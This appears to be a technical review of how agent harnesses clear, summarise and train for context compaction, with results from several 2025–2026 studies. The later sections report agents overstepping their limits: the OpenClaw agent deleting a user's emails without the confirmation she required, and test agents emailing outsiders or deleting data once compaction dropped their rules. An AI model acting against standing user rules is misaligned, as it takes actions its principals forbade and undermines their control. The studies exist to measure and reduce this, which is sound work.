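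The thinking models also didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. They didn't need those answers because the number list and all the previous words were still in the context, which was always enough to work out the correct total. An agent whose folder was never created lacks the equivalent information if no observation records the failure. More reasoning might lead it to check for the folder, but it can't learn that the folder is missing by reasoning alone.

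Telling models to recheck their previous total before each turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner and their accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Rechecking a total only repeats a calculation on text the model already has, whereas reading a file back gives it new evidence.

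The researchers also looked for the effect in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled it. They based these estimates on written descriptions of the failures and concede that such judgements are subjective. An agent might also repeat a mistake because the task is just as difficult on the next attempt, so these figures don't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

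### Removing failed attempts from the history

If errors in the context lead to more errors, a harness might improve accuracy by removing them. Sinha and colleagues tried a simple version of this by keeping only the most recent turns of the adding task. The fewer turns they kept, the longer Gemma 3 12B could continue accurately. But keeping fewer turns also shortened the context, so the improvement may not be due entirely to removing errors. The task suits this method unusually well, too, because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

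The main argument against removing failed actions from the context is that an agent may repeat a failure it has no record of. Suppose an agent receives the context $C_t$ and has a 70% chance of choosing a certain install command, which always fails. If the harness deletes the command and its error message, the next call receives $C_t$ again, and the chance is still 70%. At that rate, it takes 3.3 calls on average for the agent to choose anything else. If the error message stays in the context, the agent has a reason to choose differently, although results from MIRAGE-Bench show that models often fail to use such a record.

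Deleting the record of a failed attempt can also create a new false belief, because the attempt may have changed something before it failed. For example, suppose a script moves half of a folder's files and then crashes. If the harness then deletes the record of the script, the agent's context would contain only the old directory listing, which still includes the moved files.

A compromise is to replace the failed attempt with a short note of what the agent tried, what error it got and what had changed by then. The adding experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because its wrong answers looked just like correct ones, whereas a failed command often comes with an error message. Models may be less likely to imitate mistakes that are clearly labelled in the context. Frequent clean-ups would make a long task more expensive, because each one invalidates the cached prefix. Deleting the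 attempt entirely is safest when it changed nothing and the agent has since found an approach that works.

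## Keeping a growing history within the window

A harness can choose whether to remove failed attempts, but on a long task it eventually has to remove something because the history outgrows the context window. Shortening the history also saves money on every later call. The methods for doing this differ mainly in what information the agent can still use afterwards.

### How often the window fills

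Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens, and the harness compacts the history whenever it reaches 180,000. The initial prompt takes 10,000 tokens, each step adds 3,000, and 30,000 tokens remain after each compaction. The first compaction comes after

$$\frac{180{,}000 - 10{,}000}{3{,}000} \approx 56.7$$

steps, so at step 57. The next ones follow every $(180{,}000 - 30{,}000)/3{,}000 = 50$ steps. A task of 500 steps therefore needs nine compactions, at steps 57, 107 and so on up to 457.

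Without reduction, the history would reach 1.51 million tokens by the end, and the 500 calls would add up to about 379 million tokens of input. With compaction, the total is about 52 million, including the nine calls that write the summaries. The difference in price is proportionally smaller, because providers charge less for cached text.

But a detail from step 10 has to survive nine summaries to be available at step 500. If each summary has, for illustration, a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that it lasts to step 500 is $0.95^9$, or about 63%. A real summary is more likely to keep a detail that looks important when the model writes the summary.

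### Dropping and sampling old steps

The simplest method is to delete the oldest steps and keep the initial prompt. In the example, the 170,000 tokens left after the prompt hold 56 steps, so after step 100 the agent has no record of steps 1 to 44 and may repeat them. Vending-Bench used a similar method. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls rules based on age brittle because a detail that seems incidental early in a task can turn out to be necessary later.

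A harness can also keep old observations at intervals. Wu and Hu (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, did this with an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Besides the current observation, the model receives four earlier ones, spaced 24 steps apart:

$$\{o_{t-24},\ o_{t-48},\ o_{t-72},\ o_{t-96}\}$$

An agent can keep a sample of its past observations, spaced 24 steps apart. At step 100, the sample holds the observations from steps 76, 52, 28 and 4. The last four observations would take up about as much space but reach back only to step 96. The sample can show a trend, such as a shrinking army, but it leaves out everything in between. It therefore suits quantities that change slowly, but would work badly for a series of file edits, because missing a single edit can leave the agent with a wrong picture of what the file contains.

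Wu and Hu didn't test the sampling separately. With GPT-4o mini, their agent won 12 of 40 games against a fairly strong computer opponent, and 7 of 40 without the step that uses the sampled observations. The model also proposes new actions in that step, so removing it affected more than memory. The models they used, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are several generations old.

### Clearing tool results

In coding tasks, most of the history consists of tool results, such as file contents and test logs. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Tool-result clearing, which they call observation masking, removes old observations and keeps the agent's reasoning and commands. At step $t$, the harness replaces each observation $o_i$ as follows:

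$$o'_i = \begin{cases} \text{a short placeholder} & \text{if } i < t - M \\ o_i & \text{if } i \ge t - M \end{cases}$$

where $M$ sets how many recent observations stay in full. The context still shows that the agent opened settings.py at step 3, and the agent can open the file again if it needs the contents. This doesn't work for results that the agent can't obtain again, such as the output of a test on code that has since changed.

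Clearing can also remove outdated values that might mislead the agent. But it removes content based only on age. Lindenbauer and colleagues point out that a fixed window keeps a recent copy of a file even after the agent has modified the file.

The history still grows, but more slowly. If the observation makes up 84% of each 3,000-token step, clearing it leaves about 480 tokens plus the placeholder. With the last ten observations kept in full, the history in the example would reach 180,000 tokens at around step 300 instead of step 57.

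Developers can turn this method on in commercial products. Anthropic's servers clear old content before the prompt reaches the model, according to the company's documentation page *Context editing*. By default, they start clearing at 100,000 input tokens, remove the oldest tool results first and keep the last three tool uses with their results. Developers can exempt particular tools. They can also set a minimum amount to clear, so that the server doesn't invalidate the cached prefix to save only a few tokens. LangChain's *ClearToolUsesEdit*, part of a popular library for building agents, has the same defaults for the threshold and the number of tool uses kept.

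### Replacing the history with a summary

In compaction, the harness adds an instruction to summarise the work so far, and the model (or a second one) writes the summary. The harness then builds a new, shorter context. With a summary $m$ and the last $k$ steps kept in full, a common form is

$$\tilde{C}_t = (p,\ m,\ a_{t-k}, o_{t-k},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Each later summary covers the previous one and the steps since, so the context never grows beyond the limit. But the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what the rest of the task will require.

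Some harnesses don't keep all of $p$. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the version introduced in January 2026, which triggers a summary at 150,000 tokens by default. Its general prompt asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The server then drops every message before the summary, including the user's original request, so only the summary's restatement of that request remains. Developers can replace the prompt, or pause after the summary to put back recent messages or particular instructions.

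*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), an Anthropic tutorial since updated for a September 2026 version of the feature, shows real summaries. An agent handles five customer-support tickets, and the program requests a summary whenever the input exceeds 5,000 tokens, a threshold set low for the demonstration. By the 15th turn, the agent has read about 54,000 tokens of input, compared with 88,000 in a run without compaction on different tickets. The first summary covers two finished tickets and includes the practical lesson that searching the help articles under "shipping" returns an error.

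The second summary keeps that lesson but loses other details. The first includes the tracking number that one customer reported as invalid and the names of the two products mixed up in another customer's order. The second mentions only an invalid tracking number and a wrong item. Both tickets were closed, so this did no harm, but the agent would have had to look up the details again if either customer had written back.

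Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, triggers compaction by default at 90% of the window (UK AISI, *Compaction*), which would be 180,000 tokens in the example above. If the agent has a memory tool, Inspect warns the model to save important content before compaction. OpenAI also offers compaction on its servers, at a threshold the developer chooses, but it returns the result in encrypted form, so the developer can't read it to find out which details were kept.

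### Notes in files and separate contexts

An agent can save important details in a file before the harness removes them from the context. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model create, read, update and delete files outside the context window. Later compactions do not change the wording in a file. However, the agent has to write the note in time and open it again when it is needed. If a summary doesn't mention the file, the agent may never open it. Reading a note also takes up space in the context, and the note isn't updated automatically when the facts change.

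An agent can also give part of its task to a sub-agent with its own context. If a sub-agent reads 100,000 tokens of documentation and returns a 1,000-token answer, the main agent's history grows by only about 1,000 tokens. The main agent doesn't receive the evidence behind the answer, so it can't easily tell whether the sub-agent found something in the documentation or guessed it.

Some research systems let the agent control how its history is condensed. With Context-Folding, the agent opens a branch for a subtask and replaces the branch's steps with a short result when the subtask is finished. An AgentFold agent chooses at each step whether to condense only its latest step or merge a longer stretch of work into one entry. With MemAgent, the model reads a long text one piece at a time and rewrites a memory of limited length after each piece, so it never has the whole text in its context.

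### Clearing compared with summarising

A summary can preserve information that clearing would remove, but it requires an extra model call and may contain mistakes. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two methods using SWE-agent, with a limit of 250 turns, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require an agent to fix real software problems. Both methods kept the last ten turns in full, and the summarising method condensed 21 older turns at a time. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

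| Model | Full history | Old results cleared | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

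Clearing was the cheapest method for four of the five models, and it roughly halved the cost for every model except Qwen3-32B with thinking. The solve rates have a margin of error of about four points either way, so most of the differences between clearing and summarising could be due to chance.

Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both methods save money without significantly reducing the solve rate, but they report statistically significant declines with both for Gemini with thinking. Summarising lowered that model's solve rate by nine points. It is unclear why it did so badly there, but the result is a good reason to test a method on the model that will use it.

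Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took an average of 52 turns with summaries, 44 with clearing and 50 with the full history. The researchers suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. This is only a guess, and with Qwen3-32B, clearing, rather than summarizing, lengthened the runs. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost, partly because the provider can reuse little cached computation for those calls.

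They then combined the methods, clearing old results from the start and summarising about half as often. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the combination cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summarising alone. It also solved 2.6 percentage points more tasks than the agent with its full history, a difference of only about one task. The combination was less economical when they summarised as often as before.

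The best number of observations to keep depends on the harness. With OpenHands, another coding agent, clearing worked badly when the researchers kept only the last ten turns in full, and it matched summarising only when they kept 58. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history, whereas SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information. These results also come from 2025 models and from coding, where long tool outputs favour clearing. An agent that mostly exchanges short messages would gain much less from clearing.

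### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Mistakes in a summary are hard to detect because the agent's later steps are consistent with it. Chen and colleagues report a case in which an agent had to find a first name that fitted several clues. It had three candidates and had partly verified one, Tom, which was the correct answer. The summary listed only the other two, so the agent never finished checking Tom. In another case, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in a second. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. About 90% of the failures came from omissions.

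Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, compares a summary of the agent's history with what the agent does next. While one process writes the summary, the agent keeps working from its full history, usually for two to four steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts those steps relied on. Comparing the summary with the original history doesn't show which omissions matter, because any useful summary leaves most things out.

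If the judge gives the summary at least 7 out of 10, the harness replaces the old history with the summary and the new steps. Otherwise, the system uses the judge's diagnosis to repair the summary. In the example with the three names, an agent with its full history would have continued verifying Tom, so the judge could have noticed that his name was missing from the summary.

Chen and colleagues compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction, in which the agent waits for the summary and always accepts it. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B solved 20% to 23% of tasks with ordinary compaction and 29% to 31% with Slipstream, depending on how often compaction happened. A larger model, Seed-OSS-36B, gained 2.6 to 6.6 points. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, the gains were 1.3 to 4.6 points. Tasks also took 11% to 40% less time because the agent didn't have to wait for the summary.

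Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the check. A version that continued working during compaction but accepted every summary was about as accurate as ordinary compaction. The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the summaries on the coding tasks, but each task involved repeated compactions. With five per task and a rejection rate of 7%, about 30% of tasks would have at least one rejected summary, which could be enough to explain a gain of up to nine points.

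The coding tests triggered compaction at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below the defaults in commercial products, so the gain in ordinary use could be much smaller. The method also misses errors that appear only after the check. On the coding tasks, 88% of the errors that changed the agent's behaviour appeared within three steps. But a rule about deleting files might not matter until the agent next deletes something, perhaps a hundred steps later, so the next few steps are a poor test of whether the summary kept the rule.

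### Training agents to manage their own history

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models to write better summaries, instead of correcting the summaries afterwards. This training makes choices that led to a reward more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final result, such as whether repaired software passes its tests.

This makes it hard to assign credit to any one summary. Suppose an agent writes three summaries during a task and then fails. The first summary may have left out an essential file path, or all three may have been good and the agent may have made a wrong edit near the end. The reward is zero in both cases. Over many attempts the difference should average out, but the signal for each summary is weak.

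The quality of the summary can greatly affect an agent's performance. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the same model as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The solve rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% with the worst summariser to 55.5% with the best. Li and colleagues note that an earlier system, ReSum, trains an agent to continue from summaries but doesn't train the model that writes them.

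CompactionRL trains one model to both act and write summaries, and gives the final reward to both. A second model, the critic, estimates the likely outcome from the context at each point, and a choice gets credit to the extent that things turn out better than estimated. Training averages over tokens instead of over segments (the summaries and the stretches of text between compactions), so an attempt doesn't count for more just because it had more compactions.

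A further problem arises because training processes each segment separately. If the final reward appeared at the end of every segment, an early summary would seem to have led directly to success or failure. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the credit in each segment by

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments and $\gamma\lambda$ is a number slightly below 1. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens follow, the factor is about 0.37. This corrects for distance in time, but it can't distinguish a good summary from a bad one at the same distance.

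The researchers tested several versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, with a window of 80,000 tokens and up to three compactions. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent carries out tasks on a command line.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no training on the summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
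| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| CompactionRL without the distance correction | 63.0% | 22.5% |

Reinforcement learning without compaction accounted for 2.7 of the 6.6 points gained on SWE-bench Verified. Practice at continuing after a compaction added 2.0 points, and training on the summaries added 1.9. On Terminal-Bench, practice at continuing after a compaction led to a lower score than training without compaction, and training on the summaries then added 4.5 points. The scores are averages of three runs and vary by up to 2.8 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

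A version trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no compaction scored 64.0% and 22.1%, so good summaries can apparently make up for a smaller window. During training, CompactionRL's summaries became longer and more detailed, while summaries from the version without summary training became shorter. Li and colleagues report that the method is used in training GLM-5.2, a much larger model.

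Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a reward for each summary that doesn't depend on the final result. Their idea is that an agent should act after a compaction as it would have acted with its full history. They let the agent continue from the summary and then compute, for every token of its later actions, the probabilities that the same model would have assigned with the original context. The distortion caused by a summary $m$ is

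$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{C}, s_j)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid C, s_j)\big)\right]$$

where $C$ is the original context, $\tilde{C}$ is the compacted one, $s_j$ is the text since the compaction up to token $j$, and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical.

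Suppose the agent has two possible next actions and a 90% probability of choosing the right one with its full history. If one summary lowers this to 50%, the divergence is about 0.51. If another lowers it only to 85%, the divergence is about 0.01, so the second summary gets a higher reward. RECAP also trains the actions directly, by moving the model's probabilities after a compaction towards those it would have had with the full history. The final result still counts as a third part of the reward.

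The tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a window of 32,000 tokens. BrowseComp-Plus is a test of web research.

| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Final result and summary reward | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Final result and matched actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| All three (RECAP) | 62.8% | 51.1% |

The separate reward for summaries did little by itself, and the score on BrowseComp-Plus was lower with it. It helped only when training also taught the model to act on its summaries. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is more certain than the one on BrowseComp-Plus, where RECAP's score varied by 3.9 points between runs. The same model trained with a 128,000-token window and no compaction scored 63.8% and 55.5%, so compaction still lowered performance on the coding tasks.

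RECAP treats the agent's behaviour with its full history as the standard for a good summary. This is reasonable when the full history helps, but models can also repeat errors in their context or return to outdated values. Leaving such material out of a summary might improve the agent's decisions, but the distortion measure would penalise the change in behaviour. The reward for the final result would favour a summary that improved the outcome, but the experiments don't show how often the reward and the distortion measure conflict.

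## How standing instructions are lost in long sessions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had deleted emails from her inbox without asking, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. The deletions began after the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older history with a summary.

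Yue concluded that the compaction had removed her instruction. This is plausible, but an agent can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context, so the agent's deletions alone don't show that compaction was the cause.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the agent an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and asked it to suggest which ones to delete but not to act until told. The harness compacted the history when it reached 100,000 tokens. After that, the user's messages only told the agent to continue.

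| | Sessions with at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated once | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions without a reminder. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was gone. This makes Yue's explanation more credible, though it can't confirm what happened in her case. The evidence is also weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide, because the researchers made the sessions by continuing each of 20 histories in five slightly different ways.

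### Why the task survives and the rules do not

Yue's request was a standing instruction, a rule meant to hold for the rest of the task. Such rules are unusually vulnerable to compaction. If a summary leaves out what a coding agent wrote in a file, the agent can reopen the file, but a rule the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues argue in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that this is why agents can score well on benchmarks even when compaction has removed their rules. They ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, on benchmarks with tasks that take hours. In PaperBench, the agent has to reproduce research papers; in ProgramBench, rebuild existing programs; and in PostTrainBench, train small language models.

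The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Raising it across this range cut GPT-5.4's average number of compactions per run from 15 to 2 but barely changed its scores. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6, which also has a window of about a million tokens, barely changed either. The threshold mattered more for GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window. Its PaperBench score rose from 0.38 at the lowest threshold to about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely for the test to reveal any effect.

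The compaction method also made little difference to most scores. None of four alternatives beat an ordinary summary, not even one that saved the full history to a file the agent could open later. Some did worse with particular models. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's stayed within its margin of error.

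These results come from three research papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs of each per configuration. Moderate effects could easily go unnoticed, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support any conclusion about thresholds.

ProgramBench also allowed the researchers to check what happened to the rules. Its prompt forbids the agent to copy the original program or use the internet, and requires an original implementation. In OpenCode, the summary replaced this prompt along with everything else. The instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models often left them out:

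| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary still stated each rule. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without knowing the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Where the verdicts differed, the model had usually counted a rule as kept when the researcher hadn't, so the real losses may be slightly larger.

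Users' own instructions show a similar pattern. In 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset, Salle and colleagues found 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary dropped 19% of them. The loss was only 6% for feature requests, but 36% for instructions about how to work (such as pausing for review) and 37% for instructions about what to leave alone. A stricter judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5%, with the same large gap between feature requests and the other two groups.

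The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task. It needs the list of features to choose what to build next, but it can continue without the rule about pausing for review. This explains the omissions better than the files on disk do, since a feature the agent hasn't built yet has left no trace there either. The files do explain why the omissions lower the score so little.

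### Losses over repeated summaries

Each new summary draws on the previous one, so once a summary drops a rule, the agent usually cannot recover it. On average, across the three models in the table, about one of the three ProgramBench rules was missing after the first summary and about two were missing after the tenth.

This decline is much slower than independent losses would produce. If each summary had a two-thirds chance of keeping a rule, regardless of what happened before, the rule's chance of surviving ten summaries would be $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%.

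| Summary | Rules missing, observed | Rules missing if losses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 2.95 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

About 69% of the rules survived the first summary and 36% were still there at the tenth, so a rule that survives once tends to survive again. One possible reason is that a model copies a clearly marked list of rules from one summary to the next. Another is that some models keep rules more reliably than others. Suppose that 35% of the rules are in runs whose summaries always keep them, and that the rest have a 50% chance of surviving each summary. Then 68% would survive the first summary and 35% would survive ten, close to the observed figures. These shares are invented, and no group of rules is completely safe, because the observed losses continue after the tenth summary.

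The averages may also exaggerate how much any single run loses over time. At the lowest threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, compared with 15 times for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The averages for later compactions therefore come mostly from the GPT models, which drop more rules even in their first summaries.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

A missing rule causes harm only if the agent then does what the rule forbids. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026), who was not part of the Slipstream team, tested whether agents do so. In each episode, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some harmless work, the user asks for something that would break the rule, and a program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks it.

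The main experiment covered nine rules and seven models, with three attempts at each combination. The table shows how often the agent took the forbidden action.

| Model | Rule never given | Rule in context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
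| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it had never received them. Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference could be due to chance.

For five of the models, a judge also assessed whether the rule was still in the compacted context. The agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it remained. These counts include some runs with hostile content, so they don't describe ordinary compaction alone. A smaller test with GLM-5.1 gives cleaner evidence of cause and effect. The agent took the forbidden action 60% of the time when the summary omitted the rule, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

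Salle and colleagues found a much weaker connection in their own runs. They checked whether the agent broke each rule in the stretch of work after each ProgramBench summary. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary had dropped (23 of 3,940 cases) and 0.3% of those it had kept (3 of 1,040). Of the instructions that became relevant again in the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 that had been dropped and 26 of the 137 that had been kept. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance.

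Compaction can't have caused some of the violations, because 10 of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule on the two main ProgramBench tasks did so before the first summary. Most violations by the GPT models came after a summary that had left out the rule, but these models leave out rules so often that the timing is only weak evidence that the omission caused the violations.

The two sets of results are compatible, because every episode in the *Governance Decay* experiment ends with a request for the forbidden action, whereas many rules never come up again in ordinary work. The 30% therefore measures how badly an agent does when a missing rule is tested, not the share of long sessions that go wrong.

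### Company rules and general safety norms

The damage also depends on whether the model would behave well without the rule. Chen included five rules that make sense only within a particular organisation and four that resemble norms most models learn in training. The table shows how many percentage points compaction added to the violation rate.

| Organisation's own rule | Increase | General safety norm | Increase |
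|---|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 | Don't delete production data | 14 |
| Don't email outside the company | 62 | Don't read secret keys | 10 |
| Send reports through a set channel | 43 | Don't disclose personal data | 0 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 | Don't disable audit logging | 0 |
| Deploy only in one region | 33 | | |

The average increase was 50 points for the organisation's rules and 6 for the safety norms. A model doesn't need a reminder to refuse to disclose a customer's social security number, but it can't learn from its training that this company allows emails only in English.

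A safety test that uses only obviously harmful requests could therefore miss the problem. Yue's instruction was of the vulnerable kind, since deleting old newsletters is normal for an email assistant and was wrong only because she had asked to approve it first.

### The summariser and the length of the summary

Chen had three models act on their own and each other's summaries, using the five organisational rules and 15 episodes per combination:

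| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules 7% of the time after reading its own summaries, but 53% of the time with summaries by either of the other models. It did well in the main experiment because its summaries kept the rules. However, the claim in *Governance Decay* that violations follow the summariser and "not the agent" is too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the acting model. The average rate ranged from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across acting models.

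The software around the summariser can also matter. When Chen used the summarising component of LangMem, a library for agent memory, GLM broke the rules in 14 of 20 episodes.

These summaries were deliberately short, so that including the rule meant leaving out something else. In a separate test, reducing the word limit from 300 to 15 lowered the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23% and raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%. Few developers would limit a summary of hours of work to 15 words, so ordinary summaries should do better than the shortest ones tested.

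More space alone doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested 15 standing instructions in histories of 100,000 tokens or more, with summaries that typically ran to several hundred tokens. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. The test suite is called CONPACT, though Salle and colleagues call it COMPINT.

That average covers very different results. Two methods that don't write summaries, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes individual words, kept almost none of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of them in research sessions when its prompt had a heading for the user's constraints. With the same prompt, it kept only 7% in long chats, which the researchers had made by joining well over a hundred separate conversations. In these chats, a rule from the first conversation can look like part of a finished task.

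Retention also depended on the amount of text and the position of the instruction. With histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in tool-use sessions. At 100,000 tokens, one version of gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the instructions in the first user message and 80% of those in the last. Calling an instruction important or repeating it helped somewhat, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 mentions.

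The 81% found in real SWE-chat sessions is probably a better guide to current coding agents than 17%, because most of the models in CONPACT are small and its chats are artificial. But the researchers also tested 126 constraints from real software issues, in the histories of agents that had worked on those issues, and no method kept more than 29% of them. The rate depends too much on the summariser and the session for one figure to be useful.

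### Prohibitions that fade without compaction

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context word for word. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) studied this in scripted debugging sessions without compaction. At the second turn, the agent reads a policy file that lists three things it must do and five it must not do. All eight concern the format of its replies, so a program can check them exactly. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed report.

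These are the results for Mistral Large 3 on one of the requirements and all five prohibitions:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

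The contrast in the paper's title between prohibitions and requirements is too general for its evidence. The headline figure, a fall from 73% to 33%, is for one formatting rule in one model. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but compliance with the other prohibitions mostly held. The experiment covered 12 models, but the paper breaks down results by rule for only four. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, followed almost every rule throughout. Another, Qwen 3.5, added the required closing tag to fewer than half of its reports.

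There is still good reason to expect some difference between requirements and prohibitions. An agent that includes the incident number in every reply gives its later replies examples to follow. Avoiding bullet points leaves no comparable examples in the context, and a single lapse creates an example of the wrong behaviour. Models can continue a pattern of earlier mistakes, as they did in the adding task of Sinha and colleagues. Gamage thinks it more likely that the policy receives less attention as the context grows, but did not measure attention and concedes that the experiment can't isolate the effect of earlier examples.

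It is not known whether serious prohibitions, such as a ban on revealing passwords, fade in the same way. In *Governance Decay*, no agent broke a rule while the uncompacted history was in its context, but the paper's test of length used a history of only about 5,900 tokens, compared with roughly 35,000 in the longest contexts of the debugging sessions. Wang and colleagues placed rules at the start of histories of 100,000 tokens. Without compaction, gpt-oss-120b complied 73% of the time in a test with tools, excluding cases the judge found unclear. It complied 99.7% of the time when the rule came after a summary, close to the request. A rule at the start of a very long context can therefore need repeating even if the harness never removes it.

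### Keeping rules in the context

A simple precaution is to put standing rules in the system message, the block of instructions that many harnesses send at the start of every call and do not compact. Chen gave three models the same rules through different channels. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. It did not raise the rate when the rule was in the system message.

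However, the developer usually controls the system message, while many rules come from the user in the middle of a session. Yue gave hers in the conversation. A harness could also keep the user's first message unchanged, which would protect a rule given there but not one added later. A rule at the start of the context is also as far as possible from the agent's next action.

Asking the model for better summaries helps, but most constraints can still be lost. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the summary prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint from the user. In the difficult joined-up chats, retention rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with a Qwen model.

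A more reliable method is to keep the rules in a separate list and add it to the context after every summary. In the main experiment of *Governance Decay*, this lowered the violation rate from 30% to zero. The added text was only about 47 tokens long. The agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague, so the method didn't make them too cautious.

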